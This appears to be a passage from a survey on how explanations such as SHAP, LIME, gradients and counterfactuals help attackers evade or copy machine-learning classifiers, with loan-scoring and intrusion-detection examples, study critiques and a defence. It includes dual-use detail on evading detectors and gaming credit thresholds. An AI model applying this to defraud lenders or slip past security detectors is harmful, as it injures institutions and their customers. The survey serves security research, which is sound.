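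Okada and colleagues compared the attack only with their earlier white-box attack, which used the model's gradients to rank the features. The two had the same evasion rates on the CIC-IDS2017 detector, so replacing gradients with KernelSHAP did not reduce success there. But no baseline chose the feature at random, so the results do not show how much the explanation added. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the attack with other leading methods. Both detectors also finished their training on traffic from one small network, where a single feature may separate harmless from malicious connections more cleanly than it would elsewhere. The attacker also needs the detector's scores, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic.

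An attack with full access to a neural network can combine the ranking with a gradient. Chung and Han (2026), in *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, use DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to select a few features, and then let PGD change only those. In general form, such a masked step is

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + α · m ⊙ sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

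The mask m is 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the rest. If it selects only the instalment and the amount, the other features in the loan row stay as they are.

Chung and Han compared the attack with FGSM and ordinary PGD on X-IIoTID, a dataset of industrial network traffic. They report competitive success rates with far fewer changed features. Changing fewer features made the attack less effective, but it also lowered the altered rows' reconstruction error in an autoencoder, so a detector that flags badly reconstructed rows would be less likely to catch them.

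The attack changes fewer features by design, whereas FGSM and PGD can change every feature. To show that DeepSHAP itself helps, the attack would have to beat a version that selects the same number of features by the size of their gradients, which a white-box attacker already has. *When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) also objects that gradient steps of this kind often produce unrealistic changes. A mask limits how many features change, but the new values may still be impossible in real traffic.

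### Should an attacker change important or unimportant features?

LowProFool changes features of low importance to avoid notice, whereas FIGA changes the most important ones to change the model's decision. Gressel and colleagues explicitly reject LowProFool's reasoning. Both attacks rely on a measure of feature importance, but LowProFool uses it to represent how likely an expert is to check a feature, while FIGA uses it to represent how well the feature separates the classes.

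On a loan application, the features that matter to the model often matter to the person checking it too. Income affects the model's decision, and a loan officer will ask for payslips. But on a phishing page, the number of links in the code may matter a great deal to the detector even though a visitor never sees it. This supports Gressel and colleagues' position for phishing, where the altered page only has to look the same to its victim.

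An attacker who wants to succeed without being noticed has to compare how much each feature moves the score with how closely people check it. Suppose an application's score must rise by 0.10 for it to be approved. The table uses the weights from the LowProFool example and ignores how the term affects the instalment.

| Feature | Score gained per 0.1 of its range | Change needed | Weight for being noticed | Weighted change |
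|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.10 | 0.10 (10,000 a year) | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Term | 0.02 | 0.50 (30 months) | 0.1 | 0.05 |

FIGA's approach would favour income, which needs a much smaller change, while LowProFool would choose the term, because its weighted change is smaller. If the officer checked income half as closely, its weight would be 0.4 and its weighted change 0.04, and income would be the better choice by both standards. The same conflict arises within Kazoom and colleagues' attack, which tries important features more often but uses a distance measure that penalises changes to them more heavily.

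LowProFool's approach makes sense when a person or a document check covers the important features and the model still responds to the others. It fails when the other features have too little effect on the model's decision. In a tree ensemble, changing a feature that no tree uses cannot change the decision. In a neural network, an unimportant feature may need such a large change that it attracts attention, as the glucose values did in He and colleagues' tests of LowProFool.

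Changing the most important features makes sense when nobody inspects the row, or when people inspect something other than the features the model uses. It also suits an attacker who can change only one or two features. For example, Mangiacapre and colleagues evaded a detector in 94% of cases by changing one feature chosen with SHAP, compared with 54% when the feature was chosen at random. Itzhakev and colleagues used surrogate attacks against the gradient boosting model for Twitter data, and these also succeeded far more often with features chosen by SHAP importance than with random ones.

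Neither rule is sure to get a row past an automatic detector. Chung and Han's results suggest that changing a few important features can disturb a row less than changing many features slightly. But Itzhakev and colleagues' SHAP test flags unusual attributions, so a large change to an important feature could trigger it.

Ballet and colleagues did not have experts review the rows LowProFool altered. Gressel and colleagues checked how their altered pages looked in a browser, but that doesn't show whether a loan officer would notice a changed income. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that changing important features can move a decision than that changing unimportant ones can escape human attention.

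## Attacks that use explanations returned by the deployed system

The attackers in the previous section produced their own explanations from labelled rows or repeated queries. Some providers send an explanation with the decision, and lenders may be legally required to. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) cite two laws that require explanations of high-stakes decisions, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the US and the General Data Protection Regulation in the EU. They also quote Rohit Chopra, then head of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2022 that the law gives every refused credit applicant the right to a specific explanation, even when the lender doesn't understand its own algorithm.

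Zhong and colleagues conclude that a lawful explanation must be completely faithful, meaning it must reveal the reasoning the model actually used. This goes further than the statement, which calls only for a specific explanation. They also note that these laws entitle applicants to reasons but not to recourse (advice on what to change to get a different decision). Such advice would also be very useful to an attacker.

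### One explanation for every query

The attacker here has black-box access, and each query returns an explanation along with the decision and sometimes a score. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data, and object to calling all such access "black-box". A service that returns gradients reveals far more than one that returns only labels, even if both hide their parameters.

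Query counts can also mislead. If the bank supplies a SHAP or LIME explanation, it runs the hundreds or thousands of model evaluations itself and the attacker uses one query. Oksuz and colleagues ask studies to state which of the two they count. They also recommend comparing each attacker with an otherwise identical one who gets no explanations:

gain = success with decisions and explanations − success with decisions alone

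If an attack succeeds on 60% of rows with explanations and 45% without them, the explanations account for 15 percentage points. Many studies also change the search method when they add explanations, so their results do not isolate this gain.

The table shows what different explanations of the loan decision could reveal. The examples come from different invented models.

| Explanation | Example | What the attacker learns | What is still unknown |
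|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attribution | Instalment −0.09, income −0.08 | Which features count against the applicant | What values to try |
| Gradient | −0.0004 per unit of instalment | Which way to move, and how fast the score rises | How far the slope stays the same |
| LIME with bins | Instalment between 450 and 640: −0.07 | An influential feature and two values to try | Whether either value changes the decision |
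| Rule | Refused: instalment of 460 or more and income below 35,000 | The exact thresholds | Whether another rule also refuses the loan |
| Counterfactual | Approved: amount 10,800, instalment 450 | A row that gets the loan | Whether the applicant can produce that row |

A SHAP value often also indicates the direction in which to change a feature. If an instalment of 500 has a value of −0.09, a more typical instalment would probably score better, but the typical instalment could be higher or lower than 500.

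A counterfactual leaves the attacker with the least work, because the attacker can submit the row that the bank returned. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) warn in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that counterfactuals can show adversaries what change will alter a classification.

A loan applicant might receive two or three explanations, all for refusals. Experiments usually allow between 100 and several thousand queries, which is more realistic for a business customer with automated access to a scoring service.

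### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A counterfactual method and an evasion attack both look for a small change that produces a different decision. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare their mathematics. A popular counterfactual method by Wachter and colleagues minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

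Here f(x′) is the new row's score, s is the target score, d is the distance from the original row and λ sets how much distance matters. The C&W attack minimises

c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

where ℓ penalises a row that does not yet get the wanted decision, and c sets the weight of that penalty. Both methods trade the decision against the distance.

For a linear model with weights w, the counterfactual method's best change works out as

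r = (s − f(x)) / (‖w‖² + λ) · w

As λ approaches 0, this becomes the DeepFool step, so on the loan row it gives the same result as before, a loan of 10,642 with an instalment of 488 instead of the required 443. The bank would be offering its customer an impossible loan, so a valid explanation must meet the same constraints as a valid attack.

Pawelczyk and colleagues say the methods coincide at λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), but this does not follow from their formula. With that λ, the score for the loan row would rise only to 0.492, just short of approval. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the difference between the methods disappears as λ approaches 0.

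They also compare two methods that use a generative model to keep the new row realistic. The counterfactual method, C-CHVAE, keeps protected features such as age fixed, while the attack, NAE, does not. If no features are protected and both methods use the same generator, their objectives are identical. An attacker who respects mutability constraints therefore solves much the same problem as a bank that wants to give useful advice.

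In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, but say they differ in what the changes to the input mean. Pawelczyk and colleagues also cite Freiesleben, who treats adversarial examples as a subclass of counterfactuals.

This second view fits the loan case well. A counterfactual only has to change the decision, while an adversarial example has to make the decision wrong. If the applicant asks for a smaller loan of 10,800, the debt is easier to repay, so the bank may be right to approve it. If the applicant instead writes "permanent" on the form but still has a fixed-term contract, the risk has not changed and the approval is a mistake.

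Some cases fall between these two. An applicant might borrow the full 12,000 over 27 months instead of 24, which lowers the instalment to 444. The application is truthful, but the applicant may be no more likely to repay. If the model approves the loan only because it gives the instalment too much weight, the applicant has produced an adversarial example by following the bank's advice. Whether this has happened depends on whether the applicant would repay, which can't be determined from the row or the distance.

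### How much explanations speed up evasion

When a service does not return counterfactuals, the attacker still has to search. In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, which *Cutpurse* cites, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) study how much other explanations shorten this search. They treat explanations as a side channel, an output that unintentionally reveals something about the model.

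Their simplest attack modifies a search that, like HopSkipJump, tests random directions to estimate the gradient. It mixes each random direction n with the explanation e:

u = √λ · n + √(1 − λ) · e

The search ignores the explanation when λ = 1 and follows only the explanation when λ = 0. The experiments used λ = 0.9. On the loan row, an explanation that gives the gradient would bias every test toward a smaller amount and instalment, so the attacker would waste fewer queries.

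Quan and colleagues attacked an image classifier, ResNet-50, using 100 images that it classified correctly. The table gives the success rates when the model returned only a label and the explanation. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. In the "sizes only" column, the service hid whether each number in the explanation was positive or negative, and the attacker used a variant of the attack that makes larger random changes to important features.

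| Queries | No explanation | Gradient, sizes only | Gradient with signs | Integrated Gradients with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 61.0% | 23.8% |
| 4,000 | 5.1% | 8.5% | 98.3% | 57.6% |
| 8,000 | 18.6% | 55.9% | 100% | 76.3% |

Attacks that used the signed gradient succeeded more than three times as often with 1,000 queries as attacks without an explanation did with 8,000. Quan and colleagues estimate the reduction in queries at about tenfold. Knowing only which features mattered helped much less than also knowing which way to change them.

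A misleading explanation can limit an attack's progress. When the model also returned scores, the attack that followed Integrated Gradients had a success rate that stayed at 23.3% from 1,000 to 8,000 queries, while the success rate of the attack without explanations rose from 6.7% to 20%. The explanation helped early on but continued to guide the attack in a slightly wrong direction.

The paper attributes the tenfold saving to a less variable gradient estimate. But by its own formula, λ = 0.9 reduces the variance by only about 19% for an image. Most of the saving must have another cause, possibly that the random part was smaller in the experiments than in the formula.

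These numbers are weak evidence about tabular data. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so random directions reveal little about each one, whereas an attacker facing a smooth model with 20 numerical features can estimate every slope with about 20 extra queries if the service returns scores. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient to return. The study did not test SHAP, and its results section describes LIME's benefit for evasion as limited, although the discussion groups LIME with methods that save two to five times as many queries.

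### Copying the model first

Explanations can also help an attacker build a surrogate, a copy of the deployed model that they can attack without querying the original again. A search such as MOEVA may use 10,000 queries on one applicant, whereas a surrogate built with 1,000 queries can be used for any number of applicants. Attackers can use the same explanations for membership inference, which tests whether a person's record was in the training data.

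The number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model depends heavily on which explanation the system returns. If it returns a gradient, one query is enough to copy a linear model, because the gradient is the list of weights and the attacker can calculate the remaining constant from the score.

An exact counterfactual can reveal almost as much. In the linear loan example, moving to the nearest approved row changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The scaled amount changes by 0.027 and the scaled instalment by 0.0062, so the attacker can infer that the amount's weight is about 4.4 times the instalment's. The counterfactual also lies on the boundary, so the attacker knows the boundary for these two features. This works only if the bank measures straight-line distance, the attacker knows the scaling, and no rule such as instalment = amount / term shifts the counterfactual.

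For more complex models, Oksuz and colleagues report these results:

- Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to copy a model trained on Adult. Their copy reached about 93% fidelity, meaning that it agreed with the target on about 93% of rows, after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own.
- Wang and colleagues also request a counterfactual of the counterfactual, which gives them rows on both sides of the boundary. This was more efficient than using one side.
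- Kuppa and Le-Khac attacked security classifiers, including boosted trees. They used counterfactuals to add rows from other classes to their data, then trained a copy on the target's answers. It did better than copies made without counterfactuals.
- Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, but their attack requires the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses. *Cutpurse* notes that real services rarely offer this.

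### Which part of an explanation helps copying

*Cutpurse* examines Autolycus, the copying attack by Oksuz and colleagues mentioned earlier. Autolycus starts from a few real rows and changes the features that SHAP or LIME ranks highest. With LIME, it also uses the edges of the bins to choose which values to try. For example, if LIME divides instalments at 300, 450 and 640, an instalment of 500 lies in the bin from 450 to 640, so Autolycus next tries 449 and 641.

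The study separates the feature ranking from the bin edges. It uses all 30 combinations of six datasets and five model types, including logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. The attacker has 1,000 queries, or 100 on a small breast cancer dataset, and trains a copy of the same model type as the target. The table gives average fidelity on new rows.

| Attack | How it chooses features | Bin edges | Fidelity |
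|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | At random | None | 68.8% |
| Ranking only | LIME ranking | None | 69.6% |
| Autolycus | LIME ranking | From the service | 76.3% |
| Autolycus without explanations | At random | From the attacker's data | 76.8% |
| Cutpurse | At random | From the attacker's data | 80.1% |

The ranking alone added less than a point, while the edges added almost seven. In a separate test, choosing features by SHAP was 0.16 points worse on average than choosing at random, with differences from −11.2 to +9.8 across the combinations. The ranking helped more on average on the two datasets with only categorical features, where the ranking-only copies averaged 3.8 points more than the copies made without explanations, although some were worse.

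The edges helped most on crop, a dataset with 17 classes and seven numerical features, where the logistic regression copy had 39.5% fidelity with the ranking alone and 80.4% with the edges.

However, the edges contain no information about the model. By default, LIME places them at the quartiles of its background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without querying the service. In the 12 combinations where the edges clearly helped, edges calculated from the attacker's data worked slightly better on average than the service's. On crop, one row per class was enough for most models. The attacker's edges fell short by 5.4 points when the attacker's data lacked more than half of the classes.

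Part of the benefit may come from the size of the change rather than the position of the edge. The version without edges changes a number by 1, so it would try instalments of 499 and 501. The version with edges would try 449 and 641, which are much more likely to receive a different decision. Comparing it with random changes of the same size would show whether quartiles are especially useful.

The Cutpurse attack does not request explanations and adds two steps to the basic search. It first generates varied rows to avoid staying close to its starting examples. It then takes pairs of rows with different decisions and repeatedly halves the distance between them, which places queries near the decision boundary. Its copies averaged 6.9 points higher fidelity than those of Autolycus on the four datasets with numerical features, but 2.5 points lower on the categorical datasets. With only 100 queries,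 it could also do worse because the extra steps use up to 55 of them.

Hiding LIME's bin edges therefore gives a provider little protection against an attacker with suitable data. But the study does not cover gradients or counterfactuals, so it does not show that explanations in general are harmless. It also does not use the copies in evasion attacks. As with the surrogates discussed earlier, high agreement between a copy and the deployed model on ordinary rows does not show that altered rows that fool the copy would also fool the deployed model.

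### A defence that makes rules more specific

Rule explanations pose a greater problem because they come directly from the model. Zhong and colleagues propose a defence called FaithfulDefense for models that refuse an application if it matches at least one rule. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with an instalment of 460 or more and an income below 35,000, and 200 of 1,000 past applications match this rule. If the bank discloses the rule, the attacker learns the decision for all 200.

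FaithfulDefense adds conditions that are true of the applicant but play no part in the rule. The bank might say that it refuses applicants who have

- an instalment of 460 or more,
- an income below 35,000,
- an age of 40 or over,
- a fixed-term contract, and
- an amount above 10,000.

If only 15 past applications match all five conditions, the attacker learns the decision for 15 instead of 200. The explanation is still faithful in the paper's sense, because the bank refuses everyone who matches it. The bank doesn't disclose that it also refuses younger applicants and those with permanent contracts if they match the two real conditions.

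The defence adds conditions up to a set limit, three in the main experiments, and chooses them to minimise the number of matching rows. A fast version adds whichever condition excludes the most remaining rows and usually takes less than 0.1 seconds. If an earlier explanation also fits a new query, the bank repeats it, so similar queries reveal less.

Zhong and colleagues tested FaithfulDefense on three credit datasets with 480 to 10,459 rows, giving the attacker 2,000 queries. They compared it with disclosing the full rule, adding random conditions and giving no explanation. On the two larger datasets, the attacker's copies of the model generally made more errors under FaithfulDefense than under full disclosure or random conditions, even after all 2,000 queries. Sometimes the model was almost as hard to copy as it was without explanations. The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset.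 Zhong and colleagues plot the slowdown as curves but do not state how many times more queries the attacker needs.

LIME was sometimes slightly harder to exploit than FaithfulDefense after about 1,000 queries, but its explanations were often wrong when read as rules. On the largest dataset, 19.78% of the test applicants the model would approve matched a LIME explanation of a refusal, compared with none for FaithfulDefense.

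The defence makes explanations less useful to honest applicants. Someone who receives the five conditions can check their data and appeal, but cannot tell which conditions matter. They might spend a year looking for a permanent contract that would make no difference, or wrongly suspect the bank of refusing people because of their age. Zhong and colleagues state that the method does not aim to provide recourse, because recourse would reveal which features the model uses.

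It may also offer less protection than it did in the tests. By the paper's definition, every explanation contains all the conditions of the real rule, so an attacker could change the age to 39, receive another refusal with different added conditions, and keep only the conditions that appear in both explanations. A few such comparisons would probably expose the rule. One of the three attack strategies in the tests counts how often each feature appears in past explanations, which is similar but less precise.

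An applicant who only wants the loan may not need to identify the rule. The five conditions still include the true instalment threshold, so the applicant can ask for 11,000 over 24 months, which lowers the instalment to 458. Unless another rule applies, the bank approves the loan. Zhong and colleagues designed the defence to prevent copying and did not test it against evasion.

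## How explanation-guided attacks compare with the rest

An attacker who ranks features by SHAP value can pick different features from one who ranks them by gradient, even on the same row of the same linear model.

### Attribution and gradient on one row

Write the model's score as

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each w is a feature's weight and b is a constant. The gradient for a feature is its weight. SHAP reveals the features one at a time. Before it reveals feature i, that feature adds wᵢmᵢ to the average score, where mᵢ is its mean. Afterwards it adds wᵢxᵢ. If the features are independent, knowing one gives no information about the others, so nothing else moves, whatever the order. The SHAP value is therefore

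wᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)

Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score of a row with these two features:

| Feature | Weight (gradient) | Value | Mean | SHAP value | Score change if the value falls by 0.2 | Score change if the value moves to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

The gradient ranks A first and SHAP ranks B first. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by 0.3 by changing one feature. If the attacker can change it by at most 0.2, only changing A works. If the attacker can only replace its value with the average, only changing B works. The better ranking depends on which changes the attacker can make. For a linear model, the attacker should rank features by |wᵢ| × rᵢ, where rᵢ is how far feature i can move in the direction that lowers the score. Ranking by gradient is equivalent to using the same rᵢ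 for every feature, and ranking by SHAP is equivalent to setting rᵢ to the feature's distance from the mean. Neither ranking accounts for features the attacker can't change, such as age, for which rᵢ is 0.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws the same distinction with two investments that return 1.05 and 10 per unit. The next unit of money should go into the second, but the first accounts for more of the total return if the investor has put more than about 9.5 times as much into it. The paper calls the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one, although both describe a single row. The gradient is closer to what an attacker with a small budget needs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) describes the gradient as showing which features need the least local change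 to move the output most, but warns that this holds only near the row if the model is highly non-linear.

Attributions can also mislead an attacker about which way to move a feature. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) uses a linear example that amounts to f = x₁ − x₂ on the row (1, −1). The score is 2, and each feature contributes +1. An attacker trying to lower the score might see two equal positive attributions and lower both features by the same amount, but the changes cancel and the score stays at 2. The gradient, (1, −1), shows that the second feature has to rise to lower the score. An attacker who knows that the attributions use a baseline of zero could avoid the mistake by moving both features toward zero.

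SHAP has an advantage over gradients on a tree, where the gradient is zero. In the two-split loan tree from earlier, suppose that half of past applications have an instalment below 460 and, independently, half have an income below 35,000. The average score is then 0.525, and the loan row scores 0.40. Revealing the instalment first lowers the average by 0.025, and revealing it second lowers it by 0.075, so its SHAP value is the mean of the two changes, −0.05. The same calculation gives −0.075 for income. The signs are correct, since both features count against the applicant. But income ranks first, even though the instalment has to move only 0.02 of its range to win approval and income has to move 0.04.

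### One chosen field against three random ones

Mangiacapre and colleagues published the clearest test of a SHAP ranking in an evasion attack. They trained a neural network detector on InSDN, a public dataset of traffic from a virtual test network. The detector takes 60 values per connection (six fields at ten positions) and classifies almost every unaltered connection correctly.

In one study, researchers calculated SHAP values for 100 malicious connections and used the resulting ranking to attack 100 others. The attack moves the top-ranked value in whole-number steps toward the limits of its range until the detector classifies the connection as harmless. If that fails, it tries the second and third values in the ranking, changing only one at a time. Changing the top-ranked value worked for 94 of the 100 connections, and changing the other two worked for none of the remaining six. An attack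 that picked up to three values at random succeeded on 54%.

The two attacks did not have equal budgets. The random attack changed each chosen value only once, while the guided attack could try many settings of the same value. If each random try had the same independent chance of success, a 54% rate over three tries implies about 23% per try:

1 − (1 − 0.23)³ ≈ 0.54

At that rate, 11 random tries would reach 94%. This estimate probably overstates the random attack's success, since some connections are likely harder to disguise than others, but the guided attack may well have used more than 11 steps. It is also unclear from the paper whether the random attack ran on the connections used for the 94% figure or on those used to calculate the SHAP values.

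A field's importance did not always match how often changing it altered the detector's decision. One field accounted for 11% to 27% of the total importance, depending on the type of malicious traffic, but changing it never altered the decision in the random trials. Another field had only marginal importance, but changing it at several positions flipped the decision every time. These rates are based on few attempts. The trials used 100 connections with at most three tries each, so each of the 60 values was tried at most five times on average.

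The value that fooled the detector was also well beyond the typical value for harmless traffic. An attack that copies typical harmless values, as FIGA does with averages, would probably have stopped too early to fool the detector. A defender who checks for unusual values might catch the altered connection even though the detector accepts it.

Mangiacapre and colleagues tested one model on one dataset and did not run a gradient or search attack. Their study is good evidence that a SHAP ranking beats a few blind guesses, but it does not show whether a gradient, or trying each value in turn, would have found the same field.

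### Do evasions succeed through the changed features?

An attack can change ten features and succeed because of two of them. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, look for such cases by explaining each altered sample after it has fooled the model. With two classes, their main measures for one sample reduce to:

- precision = changed features that now count toward the wrong class / all changed features
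- error = changed features that still count toward the true class / all changed features

If an attack changes five features of a refused loan application and three now count toward approval, one toward refusal and one toward neither, the precision is 60% and the error is 20%.

The study covers eight models trained on two malware datasets or on images of handwritten digits. On average, only 55% of the altered samples had a precision above one half, and 36% of the changes worked against evasion. An attack can therefore have a high evasion rate even if many of its changes don't help. The published formula for the 55% figure divides by all altered samples, but the results are consistent only with dividing by the successful ones. For one model, for example, the rate is 95%, although only about 44% of the altered samples were misclassified.

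Amich and Eshete then used explanations before the attack to find the features that counted toward the true class, and changed only those. Average accuracy after the attack fell from 21.5% to 8.1%. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, unguided attack | Accuracy, guided attack | Wrong-way changes, unguided | Wrong-way changes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, behaviour | Logistic regression | 21.8% | 0% | 38.9% | 6.0% |
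| Malware, behaviour | Random forest | 18.6% | 0% | 60.7% | 51.3% |
| Malware, file contents | LightGBM | 56.1% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Malware, file contents | Neural network | 12.1% | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Digits | Neural network | 33.1% | 24.7% | 49.4% | 43.4% |

The fall in accuracy is evidence that explanations can improve a simple attack that otherwise chooses features without guidance. The fall in wrong-way changes is weaker evidence, because Amich and Eshete used the same explanation method to choose the features and then to evaluate them. The random forest result suggests that this evaluation was unreliable for that model, since the attack fooled the forest on every sample even though half of its changes were rated as going in the wrong direction. Amich and Eshete warn that LIME's linear approximation may explain forests poorly. They also report that SHAP values differed by about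 1% on average over 100 runs on the same image.

The error measure can also count a helpful change as an error, because a feature's attribution differs from its gradient. Suppose the average instalment is 275 and the score falls by 0.0004 for each unit of instalment. An instalment of 500 then contributes −0.09 to the score, and one of 400 contributes −0.05. Cutting the instalment from 500 to 400 raises the score by 0.04, but the change is counted as an error because the instalment still contributes toward refusal. This cannot happen in a linear model whose features are all yes or no, like those in the malware behaviour data, but it can happen with the other two datasets.

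The tests altered rows of features, not working programs. The paper does not count the queries used for explanations or compare the explanation-guided attack with a gradient-guided one.

### Comparisons with other attacks and with random choice

Khazanchi and colleagues are among the few who compare a SHAP-guided attack on tabular data with gradient attacks. They used one support vector machine and Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four numerical features. The numbers in the table are success rates for untargeted attacks. FGM is a one-step gradient attack.

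| Largest change per scaled feature | FGM | PGD | MISLEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 52% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 68% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 79% | 100% |

MISLEAD matched PGD at the smallest limit and beat it at the larger ones. In the targeted tests it sometimes did worse than FGM, with 35% against 58% for one class. MISLEAD's binary search tries several sizes of change below the limit, whereas FGM makes one change of a fixed size. PGD did worse than FGM in several targeted tests, which suggests poor settings, since PGD can take many small steps where FGM takes one. The four flower measurements have no immutable features and no constraints like those on loan data, so the results are weak evidence of how the attacks would compare on harder tables.

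If two attacks can change the input by different amounts, that difference alone can determine which one does better. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* reports 73% misclassification for a SHAP attack on images and 52% for FGSM. The attack strengths, 50 for SHAP and 0.2 for FGSM, were on different scales and were chosen to keep the changes barely visible. In another comparison, the study raised only the SHAP setting, to 60, and the rates were 98% for SHAP and 69% for FGSM. Neither comparison shows whether the SHAP attack did better because of the pixels it chose or because of the size of its changes.

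*Cutpurse* used a much better experimental design, although it measured how well attackers copy a model instead of how often they evade it. In each comparison, both attackers had the same starting rows, random numbers and maximum number of queries, and differed only in how they chose features. The study repeated this on ten data splits and retrained the target each time. The average difference from random choice was −0.16 percentage points for SHAP (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35) and −0.64 points for LIME (−2.53 to +1.18). The rankings gave no average advantage even though the attackers were given the explanations instead of having to obtain them.

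An evasion attack may benefit more, because it only needs to change the prediction for one row, not learn the model's behaviour everywhere. Itzhakev and colleagues found that choosing features by SHAP importance had a large advantage over choosing them at random on Twitter data. These findings don't contradict each other, because the value of a ranking depends on how the attack uses it.

### What SHAP costs a black-box attacker

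A black-box attacker can use KernelSHAP. The documentation for the SHAP software gives its default number of samples as

2d + 2,048

for a row with d features. With 20 features, that is 2,088 samples. In each sample, KernelSHAP keeps some features at their real values and treats the others as missing. It fills in the missing ones with values from background rows, so with 100 background rows each sample requires 100 model evaluations. Code in *SHAP Computation*, a set of course notes, confirms this by copying the whole background set once for every sample. The total is

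2,088 × 100 = 208,800 evaluations for one row.

Kazoom and colleagues do not include SHAP's queries in their query count. If they did, one default explanation would add more than 200,000 queries. That is over 1,000 times the limit for their attack's final refinement, which is 200 queries for 20 features, and about 20 times the number in a full MOEVA run, which uses about 10,000.

Cheaper settings exist. The SHAP documentation suggests replacing a large background set with a single reference value or a small summary. Another method switches features off one by one in a random order and then on again. According to release notes by ModelOriented for the R package kernelshap, each such pass needs 2d + 1 averages over the background data, and one pass gives exact values if the model has no interactions among more than two features. For 20 features, the costs are roughly:

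| Method | Model evaluations per row |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP default, 100 background rows | 208,800 |
| KernelSHAP default, one reference row | 2,088 |
| One on-and-off pass, 100 background rows | 4,100 |
| One on-and-off pass, one reference row | 41 |
| Gradient estimated by changing each feature slightly | 21 |

Estimating the gradient takes the fewest queries but fails on trees. For a tree ensemble, the attacker could use 100 queries to test five plausible values of each feature, one feature at a time. Unlike SHAP, this directly tests whether a particular change works.

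With 208,800 queries, the attacker could go much further. There are 147,350 ways to change up to three of 20 features if each has five alternative values:

(20 × 5) + (190 × 25) + (1,140 × 125) = 147,350

Trying every combination of those values takes fewer model queries than computing a single default explanation with 100 background rows, and it finds a successful combination if one exists. The default setting therefore makes little sense for a black-box attacker with only one row to alter.

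An attacker who can reuse the explanations needs fewer evaluations per row. Explaining 100 rows at the default setting takes 20.88 million evaluations, but an attacker who used the resulting ranking on 10,000 rows would need only 2,088 per row. Attackers who explain a surrogate, or who get explanations from the provider, avoid most of these evaluations of the target model.

Filling in missing features also produces impossible rows. KernelSHAP might combine an amount of 12,000 and a term of 24 months with another applicant's instalment of 280. A bank whose software calculates the instalment would never score that row. An attacker could still get SHAP values by explaining a surrogate, but those values would partly describe the model's behaviour on applications that nobody can submit.

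### The families side by side

The table lists the main kinds of attack. Unless stated otherwise, queries are those sent to the target for each row. An attacker with full access needs none because they can run the model privately.

| Family | Access | Queries | Features changed | Constraint handling | Targets | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (CAPGD, CaFA) | Full model | None | Often many; CaFA can reduce the number | Penalties and repair, or mined rules and a solver | Neural networks | CAPGD cut a loan network's robust accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2% |
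| Genetic search (MOEVA) | Scores and written constraints | About 10,000 | Any number within the distance limit | Penalties during the search | Networks, trees, foundation models | XGBoost on loans fell from 67.9% to 10.3% (Djilani and colleagues) |
| Cost-based search (Universal Greedy) | Scores | Varies with the number of affordable changes | One per step | Visits only feasible rows, but cannot handle linked features | Logistic regression, boosted trees, TabNet | 45% success on payments with a $10 budget |
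| Label-only search (HopSkipJump, Boundary) | Labels | Many | Often most | Usually none; some versions round afterwards | Any classifier | Constrained HopSkipJump changed 42.9% of CatBoost's predictions |
| Exact tree attack | All trees | None | As few as possible, if the attacker chooses that objective | Linear rules | Tree ensembles | Can prove that no successful row exists |
| Learned generator (IDSGAN) | Labels during training | Many in training, none afterwards | All except protected features | Protects fixed features, no repair | Mostly intrusion detectors | Usually weaker than gradient or search attacks (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
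| Surrogate and transfer | Similar data or the target's answers | None or many to train the surrogate, one to submit the row | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Any classifier | A loan forest fell to 6.5%, against 27.5% under direct attack |
| Global importance (FIGA) | Labelled rows | One to submit the row | 6 to 49 of 52 on the main phishing data | Ranges and rounding | Networks, trees, logistic regression | About 13% success with real phishing pages |
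| SHAP-guided | Scores or the full model for SHAP | 41 to 208,800 for a black-box explanation of 20 features, plus the attack | Often one to three, sometimes more | Varies; some studies rely on a person | Networks and trees | 94% against 54% for random choice, with unequal budgets (Mangiacapre and colleagues) |
| Explanation supplied by the service | Decisions and explanations | One per explanation, plus the attack | Depends on the attack | Only if the explanation or the attack respects the rules | Evasion tests mainly on images | About a tenfold saving in queries with signed gradients |

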